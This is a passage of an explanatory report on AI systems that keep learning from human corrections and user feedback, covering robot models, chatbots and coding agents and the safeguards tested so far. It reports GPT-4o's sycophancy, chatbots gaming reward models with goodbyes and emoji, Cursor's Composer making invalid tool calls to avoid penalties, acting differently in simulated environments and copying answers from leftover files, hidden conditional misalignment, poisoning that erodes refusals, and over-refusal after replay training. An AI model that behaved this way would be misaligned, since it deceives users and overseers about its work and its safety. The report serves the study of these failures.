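Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers train these models on many tasks and then adapt them to particular jobs. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists reinforcement learning from deployment as one way to do this.

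*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, describes a robot model that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and expert takeovers. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and a second model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. If it predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330, the robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of 20 steps. The software labels actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold "positive" and the rest "negative". The robot's model trains on both kinds of labelled action, then works with the label set to "positive". Unlike Sirius, which gives probable mistakes no weight, this method uses them as examples of what to avoid.

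The gains were largest on two difficult jobs, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Compared with the same model trained only on demonstrations for the job, throughput (successful tasks per hour) more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

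These long runs show endurance but don't give a failure rate. At the test's limit of 200 seconds per drink, 13 hours allow 234 attempts, and a 90% success rate would mean about 23 failures. Some failures are also much less serious than others. In box assembly, most failures happened because the robot ran out of time.

The learning also took a lot of data. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 with expert takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Folding T-shirts and shorts took 300 attempts per round with no takeovers, and throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. People still had to label the results and reset the scene after each attempt.

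Two design choices make this kind of learning easier to control. The robot's weights stay fixed while it collects a batch of data, so the developer can test each update before using it. Each round of training also restarts from the original pretrained checkpoint, using all the task data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift, since small changes to the weights can't accumulate from round to round. Bad corrections can still accumulate in the data, because the method labels every human correction as positive. That is reasonable only if the experts always correct the robot well, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts are inconsistent.

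*BEE* (2026) learns which parts of a correction are reliable. Its model predicts how a person would change the robot's proposed action and how much corrections vary in each direction. It then gives more weight to the directions that vary less. If people's corrections typically vary by 1 mm in height but 10 mm sideways, the variances are 1 and 100, so height counts 100 times as much. With equal amounts of data from the robot's own work, BEE averaged 91.2% success across three real tasks and one simulated task, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. It also had the lowest intervention rate on every real task.

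A robot can learn from far fewer corrections if people explain them. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a person corrects the robot and describes the intended behaviour, and a vision-language model proposes general explanations for the correction. The system applies the lesson only where it is relevant, for instance by penalising the robot for tilting a mug while putting it down. With five to eight corrections per task, the robots achieved 61.0% of the possible progress on real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The lessons also carried over to new objects and scenes. This is good evidence for few-shot learning, but the robots were far from reliable.

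Other researchers are trying to remove the human teacher. In NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, coding agents improve a robot's policy by running trials on real hardware. The resulting policies reached 99% on pass@8, which usually counts a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds on only 44% of them would reach 99%, because 1 − 0.56⁸ ≈ 0.99. In real use, the robot may not be able to try again after a mistake such as cutting the wrong cable tie.

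### Do fewer interventions mean a safer robot?

The intervention rate can fall because the robot makes fewer mistakes or because the supervisor notices fewer of them. Suppose a robot makes a serious mistake in 20% of its runs and the supervisor catches 90% of them. The supervisor then intervenes in 18% of runs, and 2% contain a mistake that nobody catches. Months later the robot makes mistakes in only 10% of runs, but the supervisor has grown used to good work and catches just 45% of them. Interventions have fallen to 4.5% of runs, but uncaught mistakes have risen to 5.5%, so the workplace is more dangerous even though the robot has improved.

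Liu and colleagues interpret shorter and rarer takeovers as signs of greater trust in the robot, but trust can be misplaced. Their stronger evidence is that the robot succeeded more often on its own as interventions fell, which inattentive supervision could not explain. They did not test whether supervisors became less attentive over weeks of work. A company could check this by occasionally making the robot begin a harmless mistake and recording whether the supervisor reacts.

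Automatic failure detection could reduce the need for people to watch a robot constantly. *ARMADA* (2025) describes a robot that detects its own failures and asks for help. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA needed more help than Sirius in the first round, so its rate had further to fall. The intervention rate also doesn't count failures that the detector misses.

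Success rates also don't measure some kinds of danger. Amin and colleagues' reward depends on time and final success, so an arm that passes close to someone's hand could receive a positive label if it saves time. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn that physical mistakes may be irreversible and can compound over a long task. They list continuous learning and fleets of robots among directions for future safety research.

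### From folding shirts to answering questions

The robot trials are good evidence that a system can improve at a fixed job by learning from human corrections. An assistant that edits a spreadsheet or tests code has a similar job, with a clear goal and a result that someone can check. Its developer could record how often people step in, test each update without human help, and restart training from the original checkpoint.

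The evidence that systems can learn safely from people's corrections is much weaker for open-ended assistants. An expert watching a robot fold a shirt knows what the finished shirt should look like and can see a mistake within seconds. A designer who asks an assistant about sales tax may not discover a mistake until an audit, and someone who asks for support with a harmful plan may approve of a bad answer. Users' preferences can also change in response to an assistant, a problem that doesn't arise in folding a shirt. Amin and colleagues' main experiments trained the model for one job at a time, so their success rates don't show whether learning to fold laundry made it worse at other work. An assistant with shared weights has to keep all its abilities as it learns, including the ability to refuse harmful requests.

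Counting interventions is also harder with an assistant. If the designer corrects an invoice before sending it, the software can record the change, but it records no intervention either when the invoice is perfect or when the designer sends it without reading it.

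## What happened when live products trained on their users

Users' reactions can mislead an assistant that learns from them, as when a designer sends an invoice without reading it. A company that trains a shared model on such reactions can collect millions of them a day, good and bad, and then serve the resulting model to everyone. Several companies have tried this since 2016 and published some of their results. Their reports cover real people on a scale that no laboratory can match, but the companies chose what to measure and publish.

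### Two early chatbots and their hostile users

In March 2016 Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that imitated a young American woman. Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit ran the project (Vanian, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, 2016). Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

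Microsoft's chatbot Tay first parroted its users and later produced offensive messages of its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users. Some of the worst tweets would have appeared even if Tay's weights had been fixed, because users could tell it to repeat their words, as the technology site Neowin reported. The public accounts don't establish how many of the other offensive tweets came from learning, so Tay is weaker evidence against learning in use than its reputation suggests.

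The Tay case does show that some people will try to teach a public system the wrong thing. Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate such people. Five days later, it accidentally released the bot again during a test, and Tay posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

Meta planned for hostile users when it put a chatbot on a public website for American adults in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, a menu asked for the reason, such as "off topic" or "rude", and the bot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta trained new versions in large batches rather than during conversations, so it had time to filter the data. A safety classifier and a list of keywords screened both sides of each conversation,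 and the bot changed the subject if either flagged a problem.

The researchers tried to filter out bad teachers by training a model on part of the feedback and checking whether its predictions agreed with the rest. They tested several versions of this on a benchmark where half the contributors were trolls. Ordinary training led to an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when everyone was helpful. Removing suspicious examples one at a time reduced the rate to 19%, and also considering each user's other examples reduced it to 12%. Knowing exactly who the trolls were would have reduced it to 8%. When there were no trolls, the method added only one percentage point of error. However, it may mistake an honest user with unusual but correct opinions for a troll, because that user also disagrees with the majority.

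Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed more than 227,000 conversations from the live site and classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic. The users' feedback was also less informative than it looked. Paid reviewers approved of 89.7% of the replies that users had liked, but also of 82.5% of those that had received no reaction and 45.8% of those that users had reported as inappropriate.

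Xu and colleagues still used this material to improve the chatbot. They trained a reward model on users' reactions and paid reviewers' verdicts to predict whether people would judge a reply good or bad, then used its predictions to train the chatbot. In a test of 213 ordinary conversations, reviewers judged 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. Inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Users of the live site also gave the new model more thumbs-ups and slightly fewer thumbs-downs.

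Experiments with a smaller version, which had 3 billion weights, showed that this kind of improvement doesn't make a model safe in hostile conversations.

| Training | Replies the reward model judged good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| Good and bad replies from live use | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| The same, plus one standard safe reply | 39.7% | 99.4% |
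| The same, plus varied safe replies and examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Training the model on what people approved of made it slightly less safe, even though the reward model had been trained partly on safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the approved replies were unsafe. Separate safety training solved most of the problem, but when that training used only one standard reply, the model gave it far too often. The last row probably overstates the success, because the same safety classifier selected the unsafe examples for training and scored the results. Still, this is one of the few cases where a company published safety figures from both before and after its model learned from live users.

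### How a thumbs-up made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

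This was one of a handful of major updates OpenAI made in a year, rather than part of a continuous process, and it went through the company's normal checks. During training, several reward signals scored each response, for instance on whether it was correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

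OpenAI hasn't published the weights of these signals, but invented numbers can show how the balance could tip. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If *k* is the share of the total reward that depends on pleasing users, then

R = (1 − k) × primary signal + k × user ratings

| *k* | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
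|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

If three separate changes each add 0.15 to *k*, the honest reply remains the better strategy after any one or two of them, but flattery becomes better after all three. A developer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but its release process included no test for sycophancy, although it had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The standard evaluations covered chat and personality as well as skills such as mathematics and coding, and the results generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model can harm well-meaning users.

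OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The group seemed to like it, but these tests measure thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, side-by-side preferences, and usage. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a good score on that measure was poor evidence that the training had worked as intended.

The best warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before release to judge whether it behaves well. Some said this one felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style, although none explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive test results, and it released the model.

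The company discovered the mistake over the weekend by monitoring early use and users' comments. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could go back this quickly and easily only because it had kept the old weights and the new ones hadn't yet accumulated anything worth saving.

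OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some updates and promised to announce even small changes. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help if people eventually regret following flattering advice. But a longer horizon isn't automatically safer, because Krueger and colleagues' simulations suggest that selecting models for long-term results can also reward them for changing their users.

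### What Meta learned from hearts and thumbs

Researchers at Meta ran a similar experiment deliberately and published more of the numbers in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can add a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions, then used it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to train new versions of the chatbot's model. They gave the heart reward three different weights and compared the resulting models in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each model.

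| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both models trained on hearts. The models became more cheerful and gained the most hearts in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the larger heart reward began to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it repeatedly said goodbye. Even the model with the smaller heart reward answered one user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

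About one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so the 28% increase means only 280 more hearts per million replies. The reward model learned to treat the 99.87% of replies without a heart as worse than the few that received one, even though they may have been good. It was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The effect on refusals matters more for safety. People rarely leave a heart when a chatbot declines a request, so the reward model sometimes penalised correct refusals. Training on hearts alone would therefore teach a model not to refuse. Han and colleagues used a small safety classifier to try to remove the examples responsible, but this barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

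A larger project at Meta trained a model for the characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of them released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Each new version trained partly on conversations with earlier ones, and its main reward came from trained reviewers who compared replies. Before release, a version had to pass automated safety tests and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.

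Seven of the eight public versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them. The model also got better at staying in character. In mildly hostile conversations with reviewers, the second version broke its instructions 26.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the eighth.

The exception was version 12. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. On conversations from internal testing, that figure was only 43.7%, and in live use the amount of engagement fell by 2.9%. The new version had learned to score well with the reward model instead of pleasing people. One symptom was a sharp rise in emoji. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning and investigate it.

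Nie and colleagues also tried models that predict users' reactions, but decided not to use them as direct rewards. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and friendly farewells are common, so the signal reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. People also gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question that had made it possible. The team used two of these signals, thumbs-ups and whether the user continued the conversation, only to help choose training examples.

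Habits can also pass from one version of a model to the next through saved conversations, even after the developer has corrected the reward. In one experiment, researchers removed all emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so extra emoji couldn't earn any reward. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the training prompts contained earlier replies full of emoji and the model copied their style.

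### Cursor's five-hour loop

Meta and OpenAI took weeks or months between versions, but Cursor trains on its users much faster. Cursor started with Tab, which predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and programmers give feedback on each suggestion by accepting or ignoring it.

The reward has to teach Tab when to stay silent as well as what to suggest. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

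0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. Training estimates how to change the weights θ from the suggestions that users have just seen:

∇J = average of R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)

Here *J* is the average reward, *s* the state of the code, *a* the suggestion and *R* its reward. The formula is exact only if the suggestions came from the current model. After every update the old data were out of date, so Cursor had to release the new model to collect more, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round. Meta's character project also benefited from fresh data. Training on conversations with the latest model instead of earlier ones increased the amount of engagement by 10.6%.

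The new Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer bad ones to ignore. Acceptance is a good training signal for this task because a programmer can usually judge a short suggestion at once.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits whole files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. It then runs automatic tests, including its own benchmark of programming tasks, and releases the new checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse.

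At this speed, Cursor could release more than 30 checkpoints a week. OpenAI took about two days to realise that its update had gone wrong, and Cursor could release nine checkpoints in that time. People would have little time to try out each one, so most of the checking has to be automatic. Safety also conflicts directly with learning speed here, because every hour of extra testing makes the training data older.

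Composer learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and Composer can complete a difficult task only 20% of the time. A real attempt then scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while an invalid call avoids the penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

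In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Tab's reward works in much the same way, but intentionally, because the model should stay silent when it is unsure. A good agent should also ask when a request is ambiguous, but Composer's reward never discouraged further questions, so the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Meta's thumbs-ups instead discouraged clarifying questions, which suggests that developers can't rely on users' reactions alone to produce the right number of questions.

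### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulated task, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want working code and will complain if they don't get it, so every attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says that Cursor's Composer model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and tries tricks in the simulated one to get a better reward. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, recovered the answers to some training tasks from leftover files instead of solving them. Real work offers fewer hidden answers. But if a model behaves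 differently in simulations, the automatic tests that Cursor runs before each release may also miss problems.

Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want". In the GPT-4o case, the reward captured something users wanted at the moment of rating. The fault earned thumbs-ups, so more feedback of the same kind would have made it worse. Users eventually helped to expose it, but OpenAI learned of it over a weekend from comments and other signals, not from the ratings, which had helped to cause it. Cursor, too, discovered Composer's excessive questions by watching how often the model edited code, not from a fall in the reward.

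Programming is probably the best case for Cursor's argument. A broken program often fails within minutes, and the programmer has a reason to say so. Someone who has received flattering advice about leaving a job may not find out for months that it was bad, and may never blame the chatbot. Code has hidden faults as well, though, and Cursor's published results would not reveal them. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, all three measures improved:

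| Measure | Change | How it could improve while safety got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the code | +2.28% | Nobody notices a security hole |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% | A false report of success satisfies the user |
| Time to respond | −10.3% | The model skips a check |

There is no sign that any of this happened, but none of the three is a measure of safety. A model that wrote working code with hidden security holes, like the one in Betley and colleagues' experiment, could do well on all of them. Cursor is also considering versions that learn from particular organisations. These versions could pick up a company's careless habits without anyone there objecting.

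Companies can get better evidence of what users want by asking them directly than by inferring it from their behavior. Facebook's recommendation system for Reels, its short videos, had relied on signals such as likes and viewing time. Its recommendations matched users' true interests only 48.3% of the time by Meta's measure, Social Media Today reports. This rose to more than 70% after Meta began to train the system on survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) still lists bias in who receives and answers the surveys as a problem to solve. Surveys also can't reveal harm that users haven't noticed.

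A system can also learn from a more precise description of its mistake. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, training on the final result alone barely penalises one wrong tool call among hundreds. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trains on it much as OpenClaw's system does. A person or program must still recognise the mistake first.

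### What live results add, and what they leave out

Live products reveal behavior that laboratory studies would miss, such as how many BlenderBot users were hostile and that some users leave hearts on goodbyes. They also have enough users to measure rare signals. The 38 students in Jain and colleagues' study of sycophancy made about 3,400 queries in two weeks. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, they would have left three or four hearts, far too few to detect even a large change.

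The A/B tests provide a proper control group, but usually only for a short time. Meta's character project compared each version with the current one for seven days, and the winner then became the new standard. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that model updates don't account for all of the long-term growth in engagement. To measure the effect of a year of learning, a company would have to keep some users on the original model all year, and none of these reports describes such a group.

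Without one, small losses can add up unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose each of Cursor's checkpoints refused 0.2% fewer harmful requests than the one before. Cursor would need roughly 20,000 test requests per checkpoint to detect such a drop from a refusal rate of 99%. With a smaller test, every update would pass, but after a month of releases every five hours the refusal rate would be about 75%. Comparing the latest checkpoint with the first would make the total drop obvious.

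The reports also measure business outcomes more thoroughly than safety. Nie and colleagues chart twelve features of the model's replies over 15 versions, including emoji, preachiness and mistaken refusals, but they don't chart harmful replies. Version 12 counted as a failure because engagement fell, but the same A/B test would have counted it as a success if it had raised engagement by making lonely people more dependent on their characters. A company-wide average could also hide harm to a small vulnerable group, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

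Outsiders can rarely check for such effects. BlenderBot is the main exception, because Meta released conversations, feedback and reviewers' verdicts to researchers. For newer products, outsiders have neither the training data nor the successive checkpoints. They know about GPT-4o's sycophancy in some detail because millions of people noticed it and OpenAI had to explain it. If users had liked the fault and not noticed it, OpenAI would have had much less reason to look for it or publish it.

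## Which safeguards have been tested, and how well they held

A developer who lets a model learn from its users can protect it by choosing what it learns from, limiting what an update does to it, and checking or restoring the system afterwards. Researchers have tested all three kinds of safeguard, but mostly on small models or in simulations.

### Screening the data

The most obvious safeguard is a filter that removes harmful examples before training. Filters reduced the damage trolls could do to BlenderBot, but Williams and colleagues' model still became manipulative by learning from borderline conversations that its filter let through. Learning in use also makes filtering harder. When a customer uploads a dataset for fine-tuning, software can examine all of it before training starts. But as *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out, a hostile user could feed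 the same material to a continually learning system one piece at a time, which is much harder to detect.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

Mixing good examples into bad training data can hide misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Some of these models behaved well in typical tests but became misaligned when a prompt contained cues from the insecure code.

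### Waiting for more than one report

Feedback can also be honest but too sparse to support a general rule. *LiSA* ("Lifelong Safety Adaptation"; Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for guardrails, which are separate checks that allow or refuse an AI agent's proposed actions. It lets a guardrail learn from users' reports of its mistakes while its weights stay fixed.

Suppose a guardrail lets an office assistant tell a colleague about a client's insurance claim, and someone reports this as a mistake. The rule "never share client information with colleagues" fits the report but would block much of the office's normal work. LiSA tries to avoid this in five steps:

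1. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three broad rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing a kind of action.
2. Software merges similar rules and counts the evidence for each one (*s*) and against it (*c*).
3. Where similar cases have received opposite verdicts, the software writes narrow rules that list what distinguished the allowed cases from the refused ones.
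4. When a new case arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant rules and discards any broad rule that lacks enough evidence. It keeps the narrow rules but shows the guardrail how much evidence each one has.
5. The guardrail decides with the help of the remaining rules, or without any if none remain.

The evidence test in step 4 starts by assuming that a rule's accuracy could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. After *s* supporting and *c* contradicting cases, the accuracy follows a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. LiSA takes the value that the accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding and uses the rule only if this value is at least 0.55. If nothing contradicts the rule, the value is

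0.05^(1/(s + 1))

This gives 0.22 after one supporting case, 0.47 after three, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a rule needs five. With one contradiction it needs about seven.

However, the way LiSA counts evidence weakens this protection. A new rule counts every report from the same day that called for the same verdict as support, whatever the report was about. If nine reports arrive and eight call for refusal, a new rule to refuse requests for client information starts with eight supporting cases and one contradiction. It passes the test immediately, even if only one of the reports concerned client information.

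Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on simulated streams of 50 or 60 cases a day for five to ten days. Two sets of cases concerned privacy and one concerned harmful tasks for agents. The table shows average scores on separate cases after the last day, from tests in which the researchers deliberately reversed some of the reports. The score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the cases that the guardrail should allow and those it should refuse.

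| What the guardrail learned from | All reports correct | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Broad rules without an evidence test | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When every report was correct, removing the evidence test hardly changed LiSA's score, which was 0.959 without it. Removing the narrow rules had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.931. When 20% of reports were reversed, removing the evidence test lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854.

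LiSA also has a mathematical guarantee, but at the default settings it only limits a broad rule's expected error rate to (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%. The experiments are better evidence, but their reporters flagged every mistake the guardrail made, whereas a real user who benefits from a wrongly allowed action has little reason to complain. The false reports were also random and independent. A coordinated group like the one Microsoft blamed for Tay's behaviour could supply five matching reports in minutes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be correlated or systematically wrong.

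### Preserving refusals during a weight update

LiSA avoids the risk of damaging a model's safety training because it leaves the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can make a model less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats this loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting and tests whether existing methods for reducing forgetting can prevent it.

The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 safety examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests that sounded dangerous, which teach a model not to refuse too much. They then fine-tuned the model on data a customer might upload: mathematics problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, or programming tasks.

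One method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety:

L = L_user + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)²

Here *L_user* is the loss on the customer's data, *θᵢ,safe* is the value of weight *i* after safety training, *Fᵢ* estimates that weight's importance for safety, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a weight is 0 after safety training, the loss on the customer's data is (θ − 1)²/2, which is lowest at θ = 1, and *λ* is 1. The weight then settles at 1/(1 + *F*). An important weight with *F* = 9 moves only to 0.1, while an unimportant one with *F* = 0.1 moves to 0.91.

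Replay methods keep some safety examples and use them again during the update. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the scores *z* that the safe model gave to each possible next token after a harmful request *x*. It trains the updated model to reproduce them:

L = L_user + λ × average of ‖f(x) − z‖²

where *f(x)* stands for the updated model's scores. The model therefore has to preserve the safe model's preferences among all possible next words, which contain more information than the text of a refusal. A variant called Refresh replays the examples but adds a brief unlearning step before each training step, to keep the model from memorising them too closely.

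A-GEM uses the stored examples to check whether each training step would make the model worse at refusing. If so, it removes the part of the step responsible and keeps the rest. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) keeps the model's internal representation of the customer's data close to the safe model's, and stores no examples. MagMax merges models after training. For each weight, it compares the change from the original model after safety training with the change after the customer's training, and keeps the larger.

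The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer, followed by the score on the customer's task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| Penalty on important weights (EWC) | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |
| Merging models (MagMax) | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |
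| Matching representations (LwF) | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| Correcting each step (A-GEM) | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| Replay with unlearning (Refresh) | 0.2% / 22.0 | 0.2% / 87.3 | 0.0% / 20.1 |
| Replay with stored scores (DER) | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |

The three methods that used stored safety examples worked best, and most of them lowered performance on the customer's task by only a few points. With the penalty on important weights, the model answered nearly half of the harmful requests after mathematics training, and its programming score fell by more than half.

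Alssum and colleagues then made 10% of the customer's data harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 77% to 87% of harmful requests, depending on the task. With DER, it did so for 2% to 6%. A-GEM became much less reliable, at 7% to 17%, probably because the harmful examples conflicted directly with the safety examples. When 30% of the mathematics data was harmful, DER's rate was still only 4.8%, while LwF's was 59.9%. LwF did well with 10% harmful data, but those results call for some caution because the paper lists exactly the same rates for clean data on all three tasks.

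DER's main drawback was excessive caution. After training on the poisoned data, its models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Models given ordinary fine-tuning refused only about 1% of these, but they refused almost no requests of any kind. DER needs few safety examples. Reducing the number from 250 to 50 raised the rate of harmful answers after poisoned mathematics training only from 2.3% to 3.5%.

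*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides further evidence for replay, from a different set of models. After the models were trained further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, attempts to get around their refusals succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%. Adding 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. Some of the models had learned their values from the start of pretraining, which did not clearly protect their refusals. These models still scored higher than the others on tests of values, although every model's scores fell.

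Replay seems to work well when an update accidentally weakens refusals, or when the stored examples resemble the attack. It has done worse when users reward subtler harm, as in Williams and colleagues' experiments on manipulation. Alssum and colleagues also tested only one customer update after safety training, on models with at most 7 billion weights. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether such protections survive a long series of varied updates.

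### Repeating character training

One proposal for models that are updated many times is to repeat part of the safety training with each update. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that a company could give its model a small amount of character training every day before releasing the new version. This training teaches a model chosen traits, such as honesty and concern for its users. The daily schedule is based on the release cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe at Cursor, but their account doesn't mention character training.

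Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure. *Side Effects of Character Training* found that most character-trained models acquired the intended traits, and also measured unintended effects on other values. If each round has side effects, they could add up over hundreds of rounds a year on a daily schedule. There is also little evidence about how long the benefits last. Anthropic improved models' alignment with training designed by automated researchers, but did not test whether the gains persisted after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

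Character training could also make a model look safer than it is. *Conditional misalignment* tested models that had learned from bad examples and then received training to be helpful, honest and harmless. Some passed safety evaluations but still misbehaved when prompts resembled the bad examples. This complicates the earlier finding by OpenAI's researchers that a few hundred harmless examples largely restored a misaligned model. A developer would need to test the retrained model on prompts that resemble recent users' data as well as on standard ones.

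### Updates that people can read
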